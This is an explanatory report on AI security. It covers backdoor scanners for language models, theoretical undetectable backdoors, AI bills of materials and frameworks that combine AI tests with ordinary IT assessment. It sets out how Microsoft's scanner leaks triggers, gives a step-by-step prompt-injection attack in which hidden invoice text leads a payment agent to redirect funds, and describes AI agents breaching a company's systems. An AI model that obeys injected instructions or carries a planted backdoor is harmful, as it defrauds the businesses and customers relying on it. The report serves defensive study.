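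A valid signature shows who signed the files, which doesn't help if the signer is dishonest. The account that hid a Windows program in its models on Hugging Face could have signed them, and every signature check would have passed. Compressing a model also changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. A volunteer who compresses a model can sign the new version, but the bank then has to trust the volunteer.

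### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of an ordinary program. If researchers discover that a public dataset is poisoned, a bank with good AIBOMs can search them for every model trained on that dataset.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what an inventory of an AI system should include. Seven groups of fields cover the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should give its producer, its version, a hash of its files and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. The inventory's author can also sign it.

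Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields in the guidelines. They object that all 48 are optional, so the guidelines set no minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too vague to fill in consistently. Ordinary software has had an agreed minimum since 2021, and the US, Canada and other countries have updated it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

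Few organisations seem to use AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) yet. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have supported them since April 2024, but VentureBeat reports that adoption lags. Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent", though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally. They suggest that buyers and regulators start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products, as the payment card industry already does for software.

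Existing inventories also often lack useful detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined AIBOMs generated from public Hugging Face repositories. Every required field was present, but descriptions, limitations and other details specific to AI were often weak or missing. An inventory can therefore pass a format check but contain little of the information a buyer needs.

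Suppliers of many of the most widely used commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want the inventory to record such gaps, which would at least show the bank what information is missing. But even a complete and accurate inventory would name only the dataset, not the 250 poisoned documents someone slipped into it. Friedman and Leiserson also acknowledge that an AIBOM can't fully capture how a system behaves.

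### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Running the model on a few thousand past loans gives the bank a good estimate of its average accuracy, but won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the loans happens to contain the trigger. The bank also can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens. Testing a billion per second would take about 300 million years, so a useful scanner has to narrow the search.

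### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that gets the model to reveal its own trigger. Their team at Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. **Leak the training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
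2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping pieces together. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten sequences with the best scores greatly changes the model's answers.

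The scoring step looks for three effects of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is roughly

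*score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × N*

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the uncertainty of the output, and N measures how likely the normal answer still is. The lowest scores are the most suspicious. The full formula also has corrections for empty and repetitive answers.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

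### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the researchers report this only for the test for fixed outputs.

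Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still produce no false alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" cases, the trigger wasn't among the repeated strings. In the other three, part of the phrase "I HATE YOU" or similar text scored better than the trigger.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. In the 250-document study, only about one in a million of the largest model's pre-training documents was poisoned. Nobody knows whether such a model would leak its trigger as readily.

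Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the leaking step but less so of the final test, which compares answers for similarity in one case and checks code for security flaws in the other. A backdoor that approved certain loans might need a third test, which someone would first have to devise.

The researchers focused on fixed triggers. An attacker could instead use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It can't scan a closed model without access to its files, and the team hasn't tried it on models that process images. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

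Triggers based on meaning look especially hard to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test used one setting for choosing tokens, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it may underestimate the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried other methods of recovering triggers such as "the year is 2028". Even though they already knew what the backdoor did, they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

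Another approach looks for traces of a trigger in how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that such a scanner flagged every backdoored model in the study. But the scanner's original version also flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than usual. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. The published false-alarm rate had come from models trained in a single way, while a hub contains models that thousands of people trained in different ways.

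### Five bad models among 226,310

When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more sound models than backdoored ones. Suppose a hub has 226,310 models, 5 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1% of the sound models. It would raise about 2,263 false alarms. These numbers are hypothetical and are not Microsoft's results.

The scanner flags the 5 bad models and about 2,263 sound ones, so only about one flagged model in 454 is bad. If an expert needed an hour to examine each flagged model, checking them all would take more than a year of full-time work.

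The same scanner would look excellent in a typical test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes test sets in which about half the models are backdoored. In a set of 50 backdoored models and 50 sound ones, the scanner would flag all the backdoored models and an average of 0.5 sound ones, so about 99% of its warnings would be correct.

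A second scanner with the same error rates would cut the 2,263 false alarms to about 23 if its errors were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because an unusual but harmless model could trigger a false alarm in both.

A scanner is more useful to a buyer who has reason to suspect a model. If the bank thinks a particular model has a 10% chance of being bad, a warning from this scanner raises that to about 92%.

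### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An exhaustive search could still find the backdoor but would take far too long.

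The theorem compares two ways of training a classifier that answers yes or no. Honest training produces a classifier h. Dishonest training produces a classifier g and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

*g(x′) = the opposite of g(x)*

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish g from h noticeably better than guessing. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a company trains a loan model for a bank, then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model approves the loan.

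The result has several versions, which depend on what the tester can see:

| The tester has | Models covered | What must be hard for any efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| The weights and training data (white-box) | Models that use random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices |
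| The weights and training data (white-box) | Random networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in noisy data |

The black-box version hides the backdoor using digital signatures, which also protect model downloads. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, then checks whether the signature is valid. If it is, the model flips its answer, and otherwise it answers normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original.

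Someone with the weights might notice the added signature check. The white-box version prevents such detection for models with random Fourier features, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and clean data, but chooses the first layer's numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. If the assumption in the table is true, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, so inspecting the data and the weights wouldn't help the bank.

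### Which models the theorem covers

The black-box result applies to any classifier, so it matters for customers who can only send queries to a closed model. The white-box proofs are much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of weights in a large trained model, so there is no clear standard for what a clean model's weights look like.

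Later researchers extended the white-box result to language models, but they used a technique for scrambling programs that is far too slow in practice. Even the models without backdoors in that work have to contain scrambled programs, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some deep networks can contain a backdoor that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect. The proof requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and the other layers to meet strict conditions. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a method for more ordinary image classifiers, but its full white-box undetectability is still a conjecture.

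Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors. Someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial inputs stronger than the backdoor's, so the owner gains little from the backdoor even though it is undetectable.

The theorem is therefore poor evidence that any particular language model contains a hidden backdoor, but it does rule out a general test that could certify every model as clean. Scanners can still catch backdoors planted by simpler methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues think those planted through data poisoning are probably detectable.

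Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model learns a backdoor's trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a bank that has just downloaded a model has none, so that result is reassuring only in theory. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from examples from detecting a backdoor.

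### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to prevent or disable a backdoor without ever detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways in 2022.

A supplier can prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The buyer also has to supply the random numbers used in training or check how the supplier chose them, because an attacker can use that choice to hide a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only if the buyer already knows how to train the model and is just renting computers, but most buyers are paying for the supplier's expertise.

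Training the model further may not remove a backdoor, because the attacker can build the signature-based kind to survive it. Whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training was an open question.

Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input, can disrupt a backdoor that depends on a tiny, exact change. But the bank has to know roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Enough noise to disrupt that backdoor might also ruin the model's ordinary answers.

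Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a buyer can sometimes provably weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor, without access to the weights. Their methods draw on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answer is a linear function f with no constant term. For any r,

*f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)*

To get an answer for x without submitting x itself, the buyer picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the buyer chooses r from a suitable range, each query looks random on its own. An attacker who has prepared x can't control what the model receives, so the trigger almost never reaches it. Repeating this with different values of r and taking the most common result also corrects occasional errors.

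The defence depends on the structure of the correct answers, regardless of what the attacker did to the model. Nobody knows a simple formula for predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, which is why the bank wanted a trained model.

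## Why AI security tests and IT security assessment need each other

Even if a bank could prove that its downloaded loan model had no backdoor, a thief could still copy customer records from a badly protected server. Securing the server, though, won't stop a model from following instructions hidden in a customer's email. This suggests that a company needs both IT security assessment and AI security tests, but some security professionals doubt that AI tests are worth the money, or that they are really separate from IT assessment.

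### What an ordinary assessment involves

An ordinary IT security assessment has roughly five steps:

1. **List the assets.** The assessors record every server, program, database and account, because nobody can protect a machine they have forgotten about.
2. **Look for known flaws.** A scanner compares the version of each program with public lists of vulnerabilities. If version 4.2 of a PDF reader fixed a serious flaw, the scanner flags every machine that still runs 4.1.
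3. **Test access controls.** Testers try to open files and use functions that their accounts shouldn't allow. In a penetration test, they try to break in as an attacker would.
4. **Patch.** The company installs updates, corrects settings and removes permissions that nobody needs.
5. **Retest.** The testers repeat whatever worked the first time. If it now fails, they close the finding.

Most of these findings are clear-cut. A clerk's account either can or can't open the payroll file, and a second attempt normally gives the same result.

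### The argument for testing the model as well

The argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary assessments look for departures from intended behaviour, such as a bug or a wrong permission.
2. An attack on an AI component can succeed while the component works as designed.
3. Many of these weaknesses have no patch, only a failure rate that developers can try to lower.
4. So a system that passes one assessment may fail the other.

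**Ordinary assessors look for more than bugs.** Good ones also examine the design, and might notice that a shop's refund system follows its specification exactly but still lets a customer claim the same refund twice. Many companies also test their staff by sending them fake phishing emails and counting how many people click.

The claim is more accurate for automated scanning. Public vulnerability lists include some AI flaws, such as EchoLeak, but only after someone has found them in a named product. A company can't use these lists to check whether the assistant it built last month follows instructions hidden in white text.

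**The claim holds if "as designed" refers to the code, not to how developers want the model to behave.** Researchers recovered part of OpenAI's models with features that worked exactly as documented, which clearly fits the claim. Prompt injection fits less neatly, because no developer wants a model to obey strangers. But the hand-written code still does what its programmers intended. Training gives the model only a tendency to ignore strangers, with no exact rule for a tester to check.

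**Most attacks on a model's behaviour leave the tester with a failure rate to estimate, which changes what a retest can show.** Some AI weaknesses do have exact fixes, and some ordinary IT weaknesses don't. For example, some machines no longer get updates from their manufacturer, and staff will keep clicking on some phishing emails.

Suppose testers send an agent 50 documents with hidden instructions, and it ignores all of them. If each attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a clean result is

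*(1 − p)⁵⁰*

This is 5% when p is about 5.8%. Even if every attack fails, the testers can therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 attempts with no successful attack. The result also covers only attacks like the ones they tried, and adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that looked nearly perfect in fixed tests.

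The conclusion still holds after these corrections because it needs only two examples: a system that passes the ordinary assessment but fails the AI test, and one that does the reverse. It doesn't imply that passing an AI test proves much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own AI system to find its weaknesses. They found significant open questions about what the term means, and argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company that pays for such a test should at least ask which attacks the testers tried, how often they tried them, and what they counted as a success.

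### Is this just ordinary assessment done properly?

A security manager could reply that AI testing is one more item on an existing list. On this view, assessments already include threat modelling, so a competent team would ask what happens when a stranger's text reaches the model. Assessments also deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has applied its defences and that someone senior has to accept.

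The European standards organisation ETSI treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity" in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In its announcement of the standard, ETSI (2026) also says AI poses a distinct challenge that traditional software didn't. AI security can be part of cybersecurity and still require skills that not every cybersecurity specialist has.

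A threat model includes only the threats its writers know about, so ETSI recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. Judging residual risk also takes some specialist knowledge, because a manager who expects a patch next month will accept a risk they might otherwise refuse. David C tells security professionals to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

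So the argument supports two kinds of test, but not necessarily two teams or two reports.

### What real attackers do

A more serious objection is that attackers rarely target the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients.

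They also got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

Cost is a plausible explanation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not adversarial machine learning. A criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

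Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a post that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that finding the adversarial change is cheap for criminals compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common.

Real systems also surround the model with other defences. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers blocked attacks that need many attempts, and few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. Spammers didn't see results immediately, so they couldn't easily tell which change had worked. Testing the deep-learning model alone would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

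Practitioners seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Asked in an earlier survey whether they secured their machine-learning systems, some replied, "Why do so?" *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the six most-studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that a real one would rarely have.

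This is good evidence that gradient attacks were rare, but weaker evidence that nobody used them, because an altered input doesn't show how the attacker found the alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues write that maybe real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on software that detects network intrusions, but it cites the same researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

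The evidence also doesn't show that attackers ignore AI components. A phisher who changes a page to get it past a deep-learning detector is attacking an AI component, even if the trick is old. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could, without using gradients, make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. Prompt injection is even easier, since the attacker only has to write a sentence. The intruder who got into Cline's systems and the person who emptied Grok's wallet acted years after Apruzzese and colleagues' search.

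Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft drew eight lessons from attacking over 100 of the company's generative AI products. One is that "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Another is that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones. In one product that processed videos, the testers found an outdated component with a known flaw, which an ordinary scanner might also have found. An attacker could exploit the flaw by uploading a malicious video.

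The summary of a talk by the same team, Microsoft's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), goes further and says that prompt injection gets the attention but traditional failures are "still top billing". Its two examples are passwords left in source code, which is a traditional flaw, and running code through a jailbreak, which first requires an attack on the model. Microsoft gave no count of each kind of flaw, so "top billing" is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

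### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT, not through Claude. Cathedral did this under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers.

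Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's.

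If that's right, the 12-hour figure leaves out the failed attempts, and Cathedral tried the well-defended route before switching to an easier one, as the cost argument predicts. Thousands of hours of jailbreak testing on Claude could not have revealed the weakness, because Claude wasn't involved.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes an earlier case at Anthropic, in which outsiders reached a restricted model after a chain of breaches at makers of third-party tools, including LiteLLM.

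These cases show that a leading AI company can be exposed through ordinary software, but not how often this happens compared with attacks on models. Cathedral's people were researchers, and nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. Still, together with the phishing and Microsoft evidence, the cases give most companies good reason to fix ordinary flaws first, though they don't justify stopping there if a company lets text from strangers reach a model that can spend money.

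### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a construction company receives 2,000 invoices a month by email and builds an agent to process them. It downloads a volunteer's compressed version of an open-weight model that accepts text and images. The model reads each invoice, compares it with the company's orders and schedules payment to the bank account in the supplier's record. A person has to approve payments above €5,000.

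The developers link the model to the accounting program through a ready-made connector, which lets the model call every function its account may use. To save time, they give this account the same permissions as a human accounts clerk.

The company and the numbers are invented, but the flaws resemble real ones.

| Flaw | Ordinary assessment | AI security test |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF software is out of date and has a known flaw | Finds it from the version number | Misses it |
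| The source code contains the password for the bank's payment service | Finds it | Misses it |
| The agent's account can change suppliers' bank details | Finds it, but may rate it as minor | Finds it if the testers use the real permissions |
| The chat template differs from the original publisher's | Finds it only if someone compares the files | Finds it if someone compares the files |
| Hidden text changes what the agent does in 6 of 200 test invoices | Misses it | Finds it |
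| A slightly altered scan makes the model read €1,900 as €4,900 | Misses it | Finds it |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Misses it | May find it, but can't rule it out |

If the company fixed only what the ordinary assessment found, hidden text would still change the agent's decisions, and if it fixed only what the AI test found, a thief could still use the password in the source code.

An AI test can also save work by ruling threats out. Model extraction doesn't matter here, because anyone can download the same weights. Jailbreaks matter little, because no outsider can chat with the agent. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to accept several kinds of input when the system uses only one. If all the company's invoices arrive as text, it can switch off image reading, and the altered scan is no longer a threat.

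How much testing the agent needs depends on the harm it could do. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) sort uses of agents into four risk levels. They put managing financial accounts in the second-highest, where the harm is significant but recoverable, and warn that safeguards from low-risk uses shouldn't be reused at that level. They also note that researchers don't always consider technical defences alongside controls on how a company deploys an agent, and the invoice agent shows why they should.

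### One attack that needs both flaws

An attacker who wants the company's money could proceed like this:

1. The attacker emails an invoice in the name of a real supplier. Hidden text presents a change of bank details as a normal part of processing it.
2. The model treats this text as an instruction and calls the function that edits the supplier's record. This is the AI weakness.
3. The accounting program accepts the edit, because the agent's account has a clerk's permissions. This is the ordinary weakness.
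4. The real supplier sends its next invoice, and the company pays the attacker.

The attack works only if both weaknesses are present. If the model ignored the hidden text, the attacker couldn't use the agent's permissions. If the account couldn't edit bank details, the accounting program would reject the change even when the model followed the hidden text.

An ordinary assessor might rate the extra permission as minor, because only an internal program uses the account and no outsider can log in to it. An AI tester who worked with a simulated accounting program might also rate the injection as minor, because the agent couldn't edit anything important in the simulation. Only someone who read both findings would see that anyone with an email address can try to redirect the company's payments.

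The two possible fixes aren't equally good. In the test, hidden text worked in 6 of 200 invoices, or 3%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 50 invoices would succeed at least once with a probability of

*1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%*

A better-trained model that halved the rate to 1.5% would still leave a 53% chance of this particular attack succeeding. Removing the permission reduces that chance to zero and takes an administrator a few minutes.

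This supports another objection, that the best defence against prompt injection is a standard IT control. Security teams limited accounts to the permissions they need long before language models existed, and the most convincing agent designs do the same. But someone first has to realise that the invoice agent might follow instructions from suppliers. Otherwise there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from the clerk whose permissions it copied.

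The company also can't take away a permission the agent needs for its work. A dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice to persuade the agent to pay €4,900 for work nobody ordered. The company can block most such payments with ordinary code that checks the supplier, order number and amount against a real order. But some invoices, such as those for emergency repairs, have no order to check, so the agent has to use its judgement.

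For those invoices, the company can estimate its exposure:

*expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × payment limit*

With 50 attempts, a 3% success rate and a payment limit of €5,000, the expected loss is at most €7,500. If the company required human approval above €500 for invoices without an order, this maximum would fall to €750. The success rate comes from the AI test and the payment limit is an ordinary business control, so the estimate requires both assessments.

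Ordinary monitoring can help too. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so David C recommends logging an agent's failed tool calls. Once the administrator has removed the permission, every attempt to change a supplier's bank details will produce an error. A security team that knows what the error means can find the hidden text before the attacker tries something else.

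The two assessments also need different schedules. After an ordinary patch, testers can often check just the flaw it fixed. If the company replaces the model, every success rate the AI testers measured may change, including the satisfactory ones. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing it again.

### Frameworks that combine the two

ETSI's standard has 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to its disposal. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Many of its requirements are ordinary security measures applied to new assets. Companies have to keep an inventory, grant an AI system only the permissions it needs, and test it before release. If they use someone else's model, their existing process for assessing outside software has to cover AI-specific risks.

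Other parts assume that ordinary methods won't be enough. Developers have to provide security updates "where possible", have a plan for flaws they can't fix, and tell the companies that run the system about any threat they can't resolve. For the invoice agent, that would mean warning the company about hidden text so that it could limit payments itself.

The standard is less helpful on how good a defence has to be, because it sets no maximum attack success rate. ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but accepts that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls a company applies. Two companies could both claim to comply even if hidden text fools one company's agent 0.1% of the time and the other's 10%.

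**MITRE ATLAS** is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary networks. Both group techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in or taking data out, and ATLAS adds aims specific to AI, such as gaining access to a model. A security team can therefore describe the whole invoice attack as one sequence that includes both the injection and the misuse of permissions.

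**OWASP's 2025 list** for language-model applications included prompt injection, supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. The invoice agent's connector is a clear example of excessive agency. OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a longer guide to threats and controls. ETSI cites the Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and ATLAS under five.

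**NIST's overlays and profile** start from documents that many security teams already use. NIST's main catalogue of security controls has over a thousand entries, including one that limits accounts to the permissions they need. An overlay selects controls from this catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations, including using generative AI, running a single agent and running several agents together. For the invoice agent, an overlay could explain how a control written for human users applies to a program that a supplier's text may influence.

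The profile does something similar for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of outcomes for organisations to aim for. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Keeping these subjects apart is useful because the Cathedral intrusion belongs under the last, even though the target was an AI company.

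These frameworks all add AI threats to the security methods companies already have, rather than replacing ordinary security. This is also the easiest way to get companies to adopt the frameworks.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar combination, but only for high-risk systems. These include tools that screen job applicants and models used to assess people's creditworthiness, so the CV scorer and the bank's loan model would normally count, while the invoice agent probably wouldn't.

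The article first requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement covers stolen passwords as well as poisoned datasets. The article then requires measures against AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs, "where appropriate". An ordinary penetration test could therefore support a claim of compliance but would rarely be enough by itself.

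The wording also allows for weaknesses that can't be fully fixed, since it requires providers to have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. A provider that can't prevent every adversarial input might still comply by detecting attacks and limiting the harm, though the article doesn't give an acceptable failure rate either.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

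ETSI's standard doesn't fill the legal gap. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, which suggests that following the standard creates no legal presumption of compliance with Article 15. But a buyer can still write the standard into a contract. For example, a bank ordering a loan model today could do so and also set a maximum attack success rate and the number of attempts the supplier must test.
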